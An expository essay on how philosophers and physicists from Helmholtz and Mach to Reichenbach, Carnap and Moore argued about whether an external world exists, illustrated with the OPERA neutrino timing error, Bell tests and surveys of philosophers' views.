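Helmholtz called the rival view, that the material world exists independently of our ideas, the realistic hypothesis. He preferred it because it was the simplest hypothesis available, a huge number of cases had confirmed it, and it made definite claims, which gave people a good basis for action. He added that an idealist who wants to describe the regularities in experience can only say that our perceptions occur as if the things in the realistic hypothesis existed.

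Some of these reasons do not count against the hypothesis that the world is a perfectly lawful dream. Such a dream would fit the confirming cases equally well, and someone who believed in it could act as successfully as a realist. The remaining reason, simplicity, does count against the idealist, who holds that experience unfolds only as if there were a material world. To predict anything, the idealist has to work out what would happen in a material world, and then add that no such world exists. Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes the dream hypothesis less probable or only less convenient.

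Helmholtz called realism an extremely useful hypothesis and warned against treating it, or any of its rivals, as dogma. The only thing he counted as a fact, free of any hypothesis, was that phenomena follow laws. But because any argument from past cases to future ones assumes that nature is regular, he held that experience could not prove that they always will, and his advice was to "have faith and keep on".

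Hatfield (2018), in *Helmholtz and Philosophy*, recounts that until at least 1855 Helmholtz thought we could infer real objects in space from our sensations, using a principle of causality known before all experience. By 1867 Helmholtz had conceded that we cannot tell whether the causes of our sensations are in space. Hatfield finds several acceptable positions in the 1878 lecture. A scientist could only record the regularities in experience, or could suppose that they have unknown causes, related to one another in ways that match the pattern of our sensations. Hatfield thinks Helmholtz preferred the second position to a full belief in material things in space.

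Hatfield also notices a conflict in the lecture. Helmholtz dismissed hypotheses as worthless phrases if observation could not test them, yet he accepted realism and idealism as legitimate hypotheses while denying that observation could decide between them. Hatfield suggests that the two make different claims about reality, even if nothing we could observe would distinguish them.

### Mach, Planck and Einstein

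The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, in *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), wanted to drop hypotheses about what lies behind our sensations. For him a table is a fairly stable combination of elements, such as colours, pressures and temperatures, to which we give a single name for convenience. We can imagine removing any one of these features and still having the table, so we suppose that something would be left if we removed them all. Mach called this supposed remainder, the "thing-in-itself", a monstrous notion, and thought it idle to say that such things produce our sensations.

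Mach's version of the bent oar was a pencil half under water. He thought its bent look and its straight feel were equally factual, and that "appearance" was a practical word for cases where we are likely to expect the wrong thing. Similarly, he said that even the wildest dream is a fact, and that we call it a dream because waking experience is so much richer and better connected. He thought the distinction was useless when there is nothing to contrast, and held that the question whether the world is real or dreamed is "devoid of all scientific meaning". Rudolf Carnap later developed a related view using modern logic.

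Mach argued that the world can consist of elements that are also my sensations without it following that only I exist, because there is no "I" to own them. The self, in his view, is one more combination of elements, held together by memory and habit, with no sharp boundary. An element counts as a sensation only when we consider how it depends on the observer's body. When a white ball turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp, studying how the colour depends on the lamp is physics. When it turns yellow because the observer has taken the drug santonin, studying how the colour depends on the nerves is physiology or psychology. Mach thought that anyone who treats the self as a real unit has to choose between a world of unknowable things outside it and a world, including other people, contained entirely within it, and he could not take the second option seriously.

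This answer works only if there are elements outside my own experience. Mach believed there were, since he credited other people with feelings, but he admitted that he never found these feelings among the things he perceived. He added them in thought, by analogy with his own, and so inferred something he could not observe. The solipsist has no more reason to allow this inference than the inference to tables, even if, as Mach might say, another person's pain is at least the same sort of thing as his own, whereas a thing behind all appearances is like nothing he has ever met.

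Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, attacked Mach's views in 1908 and returned to the subject in the early 1930s. He granted that nobody could refute a physics that confined itself to describing sensations, because two observed facts can never contradict each other. But he objected that such a physics would have too little to work with, since each person has only their own sensations, and not even the most gifted person could build physics from those alone. Physicists depend on other people's reports, and when they trust a report they have already gone beyond their own experience. Planck thought physics rested on two statements, that a real outer world exists independently of our knowing it and that we cannot know that world directly. He admitted that accepting them was a leap into metaphysics.

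One of Planck's examples was N-rays, which the respected French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and which nobody can now reproduce. Planck argued that if sensations are the only reality, physicists have no right to disregard Blondlot's. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays. The observers went on reporting the same effects, so what they saw depended on them and not on the prism. A follower of Mach can describe that result without mentioning anything behind the sensations, which is a good answer to Planck. But most physicists learned of the result by reading Wood's report, so Planck's point about relying on other people still holds.

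This point describes what physicists do. A solipsist can also rely on what seem to be other people's reports, because they have been a good guide to the rest of the solipsist's experience.

Albert Einstein took Planck's side in *Maxwell's Influence on the Evolution of the Idea of Physical Reality* (1931), calling the belief in an external world independent of the perceiver "the basis of all natural science". Because our senses give us only indirect information about this world, we have to form our picture of it by speculation and be ready to change it. In Newton's physics, reality consisted of particles moving under forces. After James Clerk Maxwell's work on electricity and magnetism, physicists came to think of it as continuous fields, a change Einstein considered the most profound since Newton. Physicists before and after the change disagreed about what the world was made of but took its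 existence for granted. Experiments could count against the particle view, but none tested this shared assumption.

Five years later Einstein (1936), in *Physics & reality*, described how we form the belief. We first pick out groups of sense impressions that keep recurring and attach the concept of a bodily object to them. We then treat this concept as largely independent of the impressions, and that is what we mean by saying that the object really exists. Einstein thought that the impressions do not force the concept on us, because the mind creates it freely. He compared the concept to a cloakroom number, which lets you collect an overcoat but isn't made from it in the way that soup is made from beef.

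According to Einstein, the only justification for supposing that real objects exist is that it helps us find our way through "the labyrinth of sense impressions". He considered it a miracle that we can bring order to them at all. Einstein's view is very close to Helmholtz's, and Mach would have accepted the justification. A solipsist could use the concept of a table in the same way and find their way around just as well. In 1949 Einstein remarked that a scientist must look like an unscrupulous opportunist to a systematic philosopher. The scientist seems to be a realist in trying to describe a world independent of perception, and a positivist in holding that concepts are justified by the order they bring to experience.

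### Popper's case for an irrefutable theory

The philosopher Karl Popper, who had made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, thought realism and its rivals were worth arguing about even if no observation could refute them. In a talk published in 1958, he pointed out that a theory can be irrefutable and false. His example was determinism, the doctrine that the past completely fixes the future, and indeterminism, which denies it. Popper thought that no observation could refute either one, but one of them must be false because they contradict each other. The same reasoning applies to solipsism and the claim that other things exist.

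Popper also gave a non-philosophical example, the claim that there is a series of Latin couplets that makes the Devil appear if a person recites it in the right way at the right time and place. No number of failed attempts would refute this claim, because there are always other couplets to try, but its irrefutability gives us no reason to believe it.

Popper proposed to judge an irrefutable theory by the problem it is meant to solve. We can ask whether it solves the problem or merely moves it elsewhere, whether another theory does better, and whether it conflicts with theories we need for other problems. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he applied this to realism. He thought nobody could prove or refute realism, but that people could argue for it, and he considered the arguments overwhelmingly in its favour.

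Popper argued that almost every theory in physics, chemistry and biology implies realism. If the earth existed before there were any living things, then something existed without anyone perceiving it. He also argued that descriptions are normally about something other than the person giving them. And he found it absurd, and rather megalomaniac, to suppose that his own mind had created Bach's music and Rembrandt's paintings, since he knew he was incapable of it.

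Popper was fond of an argument from Winston Churchill's memoirs. Astronomers calculate that a black spot will cross the sun on a certain day. You look, and the spot is there. Churchill compared this to taking a cross-bearing on a map, because what you see agrees with a calculation made without looking at the sun on that day. Popper conceded that an idealist could say we had dreamt the astronomers and their calculations too, but he thought little of a reply that anyone could make to any argument.

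These arguments show how much a person must give up to deny realism, but they do not make any experience more probable under realism than under an equivalent rival. Someone who doubts that the world exists will also doubt that the earth existed before life. A radical solipsist need not claim to have composed any music, because on that view nothing causes the experience of hearing it. Popper accepted that his case was not a proof. It gives people a reason to choose realism over the rival theory if they care about explaining things.

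### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Scientists rarely discuss the assumption, but its effect is visible when a measurement goes wrong. In September 2011, OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 physicists, announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, seemed to have travelled faster than light. CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, was sending them to a detector about 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 thousandths of a second to make the trip, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, a lead of about 18 metres. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4.

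The physicists had measured something that their best theory of space and time seemed to forbid. They treated the early arrival as a fact about a world that also contained clocks, satellites, a mountain and other people's experiments, rather than as merely a feature of their own experience. They assumed that something in that world had caused it, whether a property of neutrinos or a mistake in the distance, the clocks or the analysis.

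This assumption made results from other places relevant to OPERA's. In 1987 detectors had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before astronomers saw its light. If those neutrinos had travelled faster than light by the proportion OPERA found, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The star's neutrinos had much less energy than CERN's, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other, but anyone who believed both had to explain the difference.

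The team then repeated the measurement. At first CERN had sent the neutrinos in long pulses, and the physicists had to match the overall pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulses. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only about three nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, so the shape of the pulses was not the cause. But the new measurement used the same clock and cables as the old one, so it could not reveal a fault in them.

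Around the end of the year the team found two timing faults. An optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the underground clock was not properly plugged in. Too little light got through, so the receiver took longer to respond and the signal reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds late. This put the clock behind, and every neutrino seemed to arrive too early. The clock's own oscillator was also running at slightly the wrong frequency, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

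To find out how long the fibre had been loose, the physicists compared OPERA's timings with those of LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. Over several years, both had recorded about 300 of the same muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays. OPERA's times had been off by about 73 nanoseconds between mid-2008 and the end of 2011. After the team corrected for the faults, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, so there was no longer any sign that they were faster than light. ICARUS, another detector under the mountain, had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they travelled at the speed of light to within its margin of error.

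Suppose a solipsist had all the experiences of one of the OPERA physicists, including seeming to see the same numbers and the same badly fitted plug. Before looking at the muon records, they could work out what the records would look like if a real fibre had been loose, and so expect a shift of about 73 nanoseconds, just as a realist would. If their version of solipsism assigns these experiences the same probabilities as realism does, the episode doesn't change the relative odds of the two views.

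For the realist, one badly fitted plug delayed the signal, made the neutrinos seem fast and shifted the muon times before anybody knew about it. The loose fibre is like the unseen stairs in Hume's story of the porter. A radical solipsist cannot appeal to this hidden cause, because nobody was looking at the fibre in 2009. The solipsist can say only that the early neutrinos, the shifted muons and the sight of the plug fit together as if the fibre had been loose.

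A realist will think this a serious weakness, because the whole purpose of the investigation was to find the cause. The solipsist can answer that not everything has a cause, and that nothing in the data shows these experiences had one. The physicists checked the cables without needing to settle that dispute first. Wittgenstein thought every inquiry takes some things for granted in this way.

### What Bell tests rule out

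Bell tests, named after the physicist John Bell, are the best known of the physics experiments that seem to bear directly on whether the world is real. News reports often say that they have refuted "local realism", a term in which "realism" means something other than the belief that the world is real.

A source sends one particle of a pair to each of two distant stations. At one station an experimenter chooses between two measurements, a and a′, and at the other between b and b′. Every measurement gives either +1 or −1. For each combination of choices, multiply the two results together and average the products over many pairs. This average is the correlation E. John Clauser and three colleagues showed in 1969 how to combine the four correlations into one number:

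S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

Suppose that each particle carries instructions that fix its result for either measurement, and that what happens at one station does not affect the other. Each pair then has four fixed values, A and A′ on one side and B and B′ on the other. Its contribution to S is

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are each +1 or −1. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes either 2 or −2, so the average S must lie between −2 and 2. The same limit holds if the instructions fix only the probabilities of the results.

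Quantum mechanics predicts that S can go above 2, up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments since the 1970s have found values above 2. In 2015 a group in Delft placed its two stations 1.3 kilometres apart, so that no signal at the speed of light could get from one to the other in time to affect the result. In 245 trials the group measured an S of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20.

Such results rule out local hidden-variable theories, which explain the correlations by instructions of this kind. The argument assumes that the choice of measurement at one station does not affect the result at the other, that the choices are independent of the instructions, and that each measurement has a single definite result. A physicist who accepts the observed correlations has to give up one of these assumptions or the idea that the particles carry such instructions. In a theory developed by David Bohm, for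 example, distant particles affect one another instantly, but particles have definite positions at all times and the world is as independent of our minds as it is in Newton's physics.

All these theories describe an external world. The equivalent form of solipsism makes the experience of reading "2.42" exactly as probable as realism does, without requiring two distant stations or a signal between them. A Bell test can provide evidence against one kind of simulation, in which two computers that cannot communicate during a trial produce the results at the two stations from instructions prepared in advance. The average S in such a simulation could not exceed 2, but a single computer that produced both results could easily reach 2.42.

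### What philosophers and scientists believe

Surveys have separate questions on external-world realism and scientific realism, because a person can accept the first and reject the second. Such a person might be certain that laboratories and colleagues exist, but think that physicists' talk of electrons is only a useful way to predict instrument readings.

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the largest surveys of philosophers, the PhilPapers surveys, in 2009 and 2020. The first went to 1,972 philosophers, mostly at leading English-speaking departments, and 931 answered. The second went to 7,685 from a wider range of places, and 1,785 answered, though not everyone answered every question. The table gives the percentages who accepted each view or leaned towards it. The rest chose other answers, such as being undecided or finding the question unclear.

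| Question and answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| External world: non-sceptical realism | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| External world: scepticism | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| External world: idealism | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Science: scientific realism | 75.1% | 72.4% |
| Science: scientific anti-realism | 11.6% | 15.0% |

Few of the sceptics and idealists are likely to be solipsists, because a sceptic suspends judgement and an idealist may believe in other minds, as Berkeley did. The two surveys reached different groups of philosophers, so the small differences between their results may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

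James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén (2020) surveyed 1,798 people about scientific realism, drawn from seven sciences and from the history and philosophy of science. Natural scientists gave more realist answers than either social scientists or historians and philosophers of science. Céline Henne, Hannah Tomczyk and Christoph Sperber (2024) questioned 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of physics. On average the physicists leaned towards realism, slightly more than the philosophers did. When the researchers grouped the physicists by their answers, three of the five groups held some form of scientific realism, one treated theories as instruments for prediction, and one seemed undecided or inconsistent.

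In 2025, the journal *Nature* published a survey of more than 1,100 researchers about how they understood quantum mechanics. Nearly half regarded the wavefunction, the theory's central mathematical object, as just a useful tool, while about a third thought it represented something real. These physicists disagreed about what part of the theory describes the world, but none of the three surveys included a question about whether the world exists.

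## Evidence for a world or an empty question, 1912 to 1950

Bertrand Russell conceded in 1912 that nobody can prove that anything exists beyond their own experiences. He saw no contradiction in the idea that all of life is a dream, but he thought we had reason to reject it because our experiences are easier to explain if there are real objects. Moritz Schlick and Rudolf Carnap came to think that the dispute was not about any fact, since no experience could settle it. Hans Reichenbach then tried to show that experience favours an external world, even if it cannot prove one.

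### Russell's cat

Russell began with sense-data, his term for the colours, shapes and sounds we are immediately aware of. One argument that physical objects exist as well as sense-data is that ten people at a dinner table have different sense-data, yet it seems absurd to deny that they see the same tablecloth. Russell rejected this argument because he knew of the other diners only through his own sense-data. He needed some feature of his private experience that was evidence of something outside it.

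Russell found a reason to believe in physical objects in the behaviour of a cat, which he sees in one part of the room and later in another. A real cat would have walked across while he was looking elsewhere, but a cat consisting only of his sense-data would have stopped existing and then come back into existence in a new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals whether or not he is watching, which is easy to understand if it existed all along but odd if it did not. Nor could sense-data be hungry, since a patch of colour is "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football". Russell thought the case was stronger still with people, because it is very hard to believe that there is no thought behind the words we hear them speak.

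He concluded that the existence of real objects was the simpler hypothesis. Philosophers now call this kind of argument inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence.

Schwitzgebel and Moore, who later designed experiments along Russell's lines, think he made the case for an external world look too easy. We also meet hungry cats in dreams, though those cats feel no hunger. Russell answered that waking life suggests our dreams, and that science can more or less explain them if there is a physical world. A banging door, for example, may make someone dream of a naval battle. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that a solipsist can offer an equally sketchy explanation, in which the cat is an imperfect projection of what the solipsist knows about themselves.

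They also doubt that realism is simple, because it commits us to billions of people and far more other things, while the solipsist believes in a single stream of experience. But Russell was comparing how much each view leaves unexplained, not how many things it includes. By that measure, one cat with a stomach may do better than a long list of rules about when cat-like patches of colour appear and how they behave. He gave no way to weigh the two kinds of simplicity against each other.

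Russell's cat example is evidence against only some versions of solipsism. If a version gives no reason to expect a cat to be hungrier after six hours than after one, each time the cat asks for food after a long gap is evidence against it. A version that assigns the same probabilities as realism predicts these requests equally well. Russell can object only that it is a worse explanation, and he has to assume that worse explanations are less probable before any evidence is considered.

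In 1914 Russell also dismissed the argument that had impressed Berkeley, that something other than ourselves must produce the experiences we do not choose. Schwitzgebel and Moore's paper describes trying to draw the queen of clubs from a pack by force of will and getting the ten of diamonds. It also describes the colours that drift about when the eyes seem to close, which nobody can predict or control. A solipsist can treat both as patterns or randomness within experience, just as a physicist may accept that some material events are random without looking for a further cause.

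### Second thoughts in 1914

Russell's 1914 lectures on the external world were more cautious. Suppose an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and we then see part of the moon go dark. Russell pointed out that this confirms only that we would have a certain sense-datum. Any part of the prediction about something other than sense-data remains unconfirmed.

He therefore tried to describe the common-sense world using only appearances. A penny looks round from above, thin from the side, and larger from close by. Russell proposed that the penny is the whole system of its appearances from every point of view, occupied or not. This removes the hidden object behind the appearances, but the system still includes appearances to other people and from points of view that nobody occupies, which Russell never experienced. He admitted that he had so far given no positive reason to believe in them. He had shown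 only that his account was consistent and fitted the facts.

He also weakened his earlier argument about the cat. He now called it a prejudice to think that something cannot have effects after it has ceased to exist. If it can, a meal I saw at noon might cause me to see a contented cat at one o'clock, with nothing in between.

Russell now had a better answer about dreams than before. We dismiss them because they do not form a consistent whole, either with each other or with waking life. A man who dreamt every night of the same people, with settled characters and growing older each year, might find it hard to tell which world was real. So the waking cat's regular habits over many years count in its favour, not its hungry look. This is still not a proof, and Russell recommended belief in other minds as a working hypothesis that organises a vast number of facts and never leads us astray.

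Regular habits are evidence only for someone who trusts their memory. In 1921 Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. Nothing that happens now or later could disprove this, because a memory occurs in the present and could be the same even if the event it seems to record never happened. Russell called such hypotheses "logically tenable, but uninteresting", and used this one only to analyse memory. But it shows that his argument of 1912 took the reliability of memory for granted. If the world began five minutes ago, a cat that seems to have eaten at noon, six hours ago, never had that meal, because there was no noon.

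### A dispute that no experience could decide

Carnap took Russell's project of building the world out of experience further than anyone before him. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928) he started with whole momentary experiences and one relation, which holds between two experiences when a person remembers one as partly similar to the other. From these he tried to define colours and the field of vision, then visible things and the person's own body, then the objects of physics, and finally other people's minds, from how their bodies behave.

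Carnap began with one stream of experience because a person's knowledge begins there, but he did not deny that other streams existed. He called this starting point "methodological solipsism". He also held that the original experiences belong to nobody, since the difference between "me" and "you" appears only later in the construction.

Carnap's construction ran into trouble when he had to assign colours to points in space, including points nobody is looking at. He gave guidelines, such as letting unseen things change as little as possible. But the best arrangement depends on all of a person's experiences, and a new experience can change it. W. V. Quine pointed out in 1951 that Carnap had therefore not shown how to translate a single sentence about a physical thing into sentences about experience.

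Also in 1928, Carnap used an example to criticize the dispute about the external world. A realist and an idealist, both geographers, travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They use the same methods and agree on whether it is there and, if so, on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when they turn to philosophy. The realist adds that the mountain exists independently of any mind, and the idealist denies it. Carnap held that neither claim has factual content, because nothing either geographer could observe would count for or against it.

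Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, had once been a realist. He argued that we can explain words with other words, but that eventually we must point to something in experience. He therefore held that understanding a statement means knowing which experiences would show it to be true. In a 1932 reply to Planck, he imagined someone saying that every electron has a core that never affects anything. If asked what would be different without the core, this person would have to answer that nothing would. Schlick concluded that the person had not made a claim at all, and he thought the same of statements about a reality hidden behind all possible experience.

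Schlick and Carnap accepted that tables are real in the everyday sense, which distinguishes a table from a dream or a trick of the light and which we can check. They objected only to claims about reality that no check could settle. On their view, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation with visible glitches would be an ordinary factual one, while the hypothesis of a flawless simulation would differ from realism only in words.

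Schlick also argued specifically against solipsism. Solipsists often say that they can feel only their own pain. Schlick imagined a world in which he felt pain whenever someone hurt a friend's body. If the solipsist allows that this would be feeling the friend's pain, the claim is an ordinary one that might have been false. If the solipsist insists that it would still be Schlick's own pain, because he feels it, the claim is only a rule about how to use the words "my pain". The argument works against a solipsist who relies on the impossibility of sharing experiences. It is less effective against someone who says that there are these experiences and nothing else, since that claim does not mention whose they are.

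The five-minute hypothesis shows a difficulty with Schlick and Carnap's view. No observation could distinguish it from the ordinary account of the past, so on their view there is no factual difference between the two. But if the ordinary account is true, millions of people suffered in the First World War, and if the hypothesis is true, nobody did. Most of us would call that a factual difference even if every record and memory were the same. Popper's point that a theory can be both irrefutable and false suggests the same conclusion.

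Critics also asked how the principle about meaning could meet its own standard. No experience shows that a statement must be testable by experience to have factual content, and the principle is not true by definition, as "bachelors are unmarried" is. Its defenders usually answered that it was a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", to be judged by its usefulness. But realists and solipsists can both decline a proposal, and it gives no one a reason to believe that there is no fact about the external world.

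### Reichenbach's cube

The strictest form of the principle also ruled out too much science, because no finite number of observations can fully verify a law of nature or a prediction about next year. By 1936 Carnap had replaced verification with degrees of confirmation, and Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, had come to a similar view. Salmon (1999) explains in *Ornithology in a cubical world* that for Reichenbach a sentence has factual meaning if it is physically possible to obtain evidence that gives it some probability.

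Neuber (2021), in *Reichenbach*, explains how this allowed for an external world in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). A statement about a physical thing implies endless predictions, but anyone's observations are finite, so the statement's meaning always goes beyond them. Reichenbach argued that external things are related to our sense impressions as a bird is to its shadows, not as a wall is to its bricks. A wall is only its bricks in a certain arrangement and cannot exist without them. We can infer a bird from its shadows with some probability, but it still exists at night, when it casts none.

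Reichenbach illustrated this with people who spend their lives inside a huge cube. Its walls are translucent white cloth, and the people cannot get near enough to touch them. Birds fly outside, and light from above casts their shadows on the ceiling. Mirrors cast a second set on one of the side walls. At first the people think the dark spots are all there is. Then a physicist, whom Reichenbach calls Copernicus, looks at the spots through a telescope. He sees that they are shaped like animals, and that each spot on the ceiling has a matching spot on the wall that flaps its wings at the same time. He concludes that a single thing outside the cube causes each pair of spots.

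A positivist in the cube would reply that Copernicus learned everything he knows about his birds from the spots, so talking about birds is just another way of talking about pairs of spots. Reichenbach answered that the two descriptions are not equivalent, because if there are only spots, the agreement between the paired spots is an enormous coincidence.

In 2011 the philosopher Elliott Sober took this argument apart and found two arguments in it. One uses only likelihoods. Let i be a spot on the ceiling, j its partner on the wall, and F a property such as flapping. The people in the cube observe that

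frequency(i is F and j is F) > frequency(i is F) × frequency(j is F)

so the two go together more often than they would if they were independent. If O stands for this observation, then

P(O | common cause) > P(O | coincidence)

and O therefore favours a common cause over coincidence. The advantage can be very large. Suppose that each spot flaps in one moment out of ten, and that the two agree, either both flapping or both still, in a hundred moments out of a hundred. If the spots are independent of each other, and each moment of the others, they agree in any given moment with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The chance of a hundred agreements is 0.82 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 400 million. If one bird casts both shadows, agreement is certain.

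But the positivist can explain the agreement without coincidence. A rival physicist in the cube could propose a law that the ceiling spot's flapping makes the wall spot flap too, perhaps by sending out undetectable waves. Like the bird hypothesis, this law makes a hundred agreements certain, so the likelihoods are equal and the observation does not favour the bird. The rival must also explain why the wall spot rises and falls with the bird's height while the ceiling spot does not, but could attribute the wall spot's movement to a further hidden property of the ceiling spot.

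A solipsist can argue the same way about experience. If a realist says that a wave causes both a sight and a sound, the solipsist can reply that such sights and sounds occur together by a law of experience.

Copernicus needs a reason to think the bird more probable in advance than the law if he is to prefer it. Reichenbach's reason was that whenever people inside the cube had found two matching shadows, they had also found a third thing that cast them both. This rule is unreliable, because a spot on one thin screen can show through on a second screen behind it, so that one spot produces the other. Even if the rule held everywhere inside the cube, there is no similar rule for experience as a whole, because nobody has ever compared experiences with whatever might lie behind them to find out how often anything does.

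Reichenbach's theory of probability made this problem worse because it defined a probability as a frequency, such as the proportion of coin tosses that land heads. Neuber quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's objection that universes, with or without external worlds, are "not so plentiful as blackberries", so there is no frequency to measure. Nagel also objected that people who know they live behind a wall already know that the wall has another side. Psillos (2011), in *On Reichenbach's argument for scientific realism*, likewise finds an essential difference between inferring unobservable things from observable ones and inferring a world from sensations, and argues that Reichenbach reluctantly came to accept this difference. Darren Bradley has since tried to supply the missing prior probabilities by appealing to simplicity and explanation.

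### Waves on a beach

Sober thought interventions could strengthen the argument. The people in the cube can only watch the spots, but we can change our experiences and see what follows. Sober imagines sitting on a beach, where the sight of breaking waves goes with the sound of crashing. He still hears the waves when he closes his eyes and still sees them when he blocks his ears, so neither experience causes the other, and something else presumably causes both.

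A solipsist could look for this cause within experience, and Sober considers the intention to go to the beach. A common cause C of a sight V and a sound A should account for the connection between them, so that once we take C into account the two are independent:

P(V and A | C) = P(V | C) × P(A | C)

The intention fails this test. It explains why Sober has beach-like experiences at all, but the waves keep breaking and crashing in step while the intention stays the same. He challenges the solipsist to find a better candidate.

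The solipsist can suggest that the cause is an earlier experience of the beach. Each moment's sights and sounds then cause those of the next. While Sober's eyes are shut, the sounds he hears cause the sounds that follow and determine what he will see when he opens his eyes. If he also blocks his ears, his belief that he is still at the beach has to cause what he experiences next. This explanation is much less convincing over a longer gap. If he sleeps for three hours, he may wake to find that the tide has gone out by the right amount, even though he had no belief about the tide when he fell asleep. The solipsist then has to say that an experience at noon directly caused one at three o'clock, a possibility that Russell had refused to rule out in 1914.

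Sober's beach experiment rules out the simplest such law, that the sight always brings the sound with it. The solipsist must then adopt more complicated laws, which the experiment does not exclude. How much that counts again depends on the priors. A radical solipsist who denies that experiences have causes will not look for a common cause at all.

### An objection from quantum correlations

A critic of Sober argued in 2021 that physics contains connections of the kind Sober thought called for a common cause, yet have no common cause. The example is a device that the physicist David Mermin invented to explain quantum entanglement to general readers. *Answering Mermin's challenge with conservation per no preferred reference frame* (2021) reports that Richard Feynman called Mermin's 1981 paper one of the most beautiful he knew.

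The device is a simplified Bell test. Each of its two detectors has three settings, chosen at random for every pair of particles, and flashes red or green. When the two detectors have the same setting, the colours always match. Across all runs, the colours match half the time.

As in other Bell tests, instructions carried from the source cannot explain these results. With three settings and two colours, any instructions must give at least two settings the same colour, so the colours would match in at least five of the nine combinations of settings, or about 56% of the time.

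The flashes are connected, but neither produces the other by any ordinary signal, and nothing the particles carried from the source makes the flashes independent in the way Sober requires. Some physicists avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the assumptions of Bell's argument. Unless one of them is right, we can't always infer that two connected events have a common cause when neither causes the other.

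Sober can correctly answer that waves are not entangled particles, and that the step works well for large everyday things. But we know this from cases where we could examine the things as well as their effects. Those cases don't show how often the step works when it leads from experience to a world outside it, which was Nagel's complaint about Reichenbach.

Sober's critic thought that another defence against solipsism was still open. QBists, physicists whose own view comes close to solipsism, use this defence. They hold that quantum theory is a tool each person uses to work out what to expect from their own future experiences. *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics* (2026) reports that one QBist, Christopher Fuchs, answers the charge of solipsism by saying that a measurement in QBism is by definition an action on the world outside the person who makes it, so the theory excludes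 solipsism from the start. This reply shows that QBists are not solipsists, but it gives a solipsist no reason to change their mind, because the definition already assumes an external world.

### Choosing a language

Reichenbach also had an argument for realism that did not depend on the cube. In the same book, he treated realism and positivism as two languages and argued for the realist one because it is more useful. Some choices of language make no difference, such as the choice between miles and kilometres. But Reichenbach thought that someone who spoke only of their own experiences could not justify many things people reasonably do, such as buying life insurance, since the buyer will never experience the benefit to the family.

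Neuber finds that Reichenbach moved further in this direction and by 1951 regarded the ordinary language of physical things as one of several equivalent descriptions. In his view, we can use evidence to establish claims about unobserved objects only after adopting a rule that they obey the same laws as observed ones, and this rule is a matter of definition. The inference from the shadows to the birds therefore depends on a decision about language that we cannot settle with evidence.

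In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap called a system of rules for talking about a kind of thing a framework, and distinguished questions asked within a framework from questions about the framework as a whole. Within the framework of everyday things, we can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, or whether unicorns are real. We answer these questions by looking for evidence, and to call something real is to say that it fits in space and time among the other things we accept. Philosophers also ask whether the whole world of things is real. Carnap thought this question had no answer, because "real" means belonging to the system of things, and so the word cannot sensibly be applied to the system itself.

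Carnap suggested that people who ask whether the world of things is real may be asking a practical question, whether to go on talking about things. We could instead restrict ourselves to a language of sense-data, or even stop talking. The language of things works very well for most everyday purposes, and Carnap concluded, "This fact makes it advisable to accept the thing language". He thought it would be a mistake to call this fact evidence that the world of things is real. On this view, both Carnap and a solipsist could speak of tables without holding any belief about the reality of the world as a whole.

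The brain in a vat does not fit this scheme well. Brains and vats are things, so "Is my brain in a vat?" looks like a question within the framework, with a factual answer. The framework's rules for weighing evidence would presumably lead us to answer no, as they do when we ask whether unicorns exist. But a brain in a vat that had the same experiences and followed the same rules would also answer no, and its answer would be false.

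Quine rejected Carnap's distinction. He argued that there is no sharp line between factual and practical questions, because scientists choose between hypotheses partly for their simplicity and usefulness, the same grounds on which Carnap wanted us to choose a framework. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that most philosophers consider the distinction long refuted, largely because of Quine, but argues that Quine's criticisms do not undermine its central points. If Quine is right, the success of the language of things can count as evidence that such things exist, just as the success of atomic theory counts as evidence for atoms.

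## Moore, Wittgenstein and assumptions that need no proof, 1939 to 2026

Carnap thought that evidence could settle whether there is a piece of paper on the desk, but not whether the whole world of things is real. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held that a piece of paper is an external thing, so anyone who knows there is one on the desk can prove in a single step that there is an external world.

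In *Proof of an External World*, a lecture to the British Academy in November 1939, Moore held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He said that the premise of a proof must differ from the conclusion, that the person giving the proof must know the premise, and that the conclusion must follow from it. Moore thought his proof met all three conditions, and that it would be absurd to suggest he believed but did not know that his hands were there.

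Moore compared his proof with proving that a page contains three misprints, which you can do by pointing to each one. But a person who doubts the misprints already accepts that there is a page to look at, which a person who doubts the external world does not.

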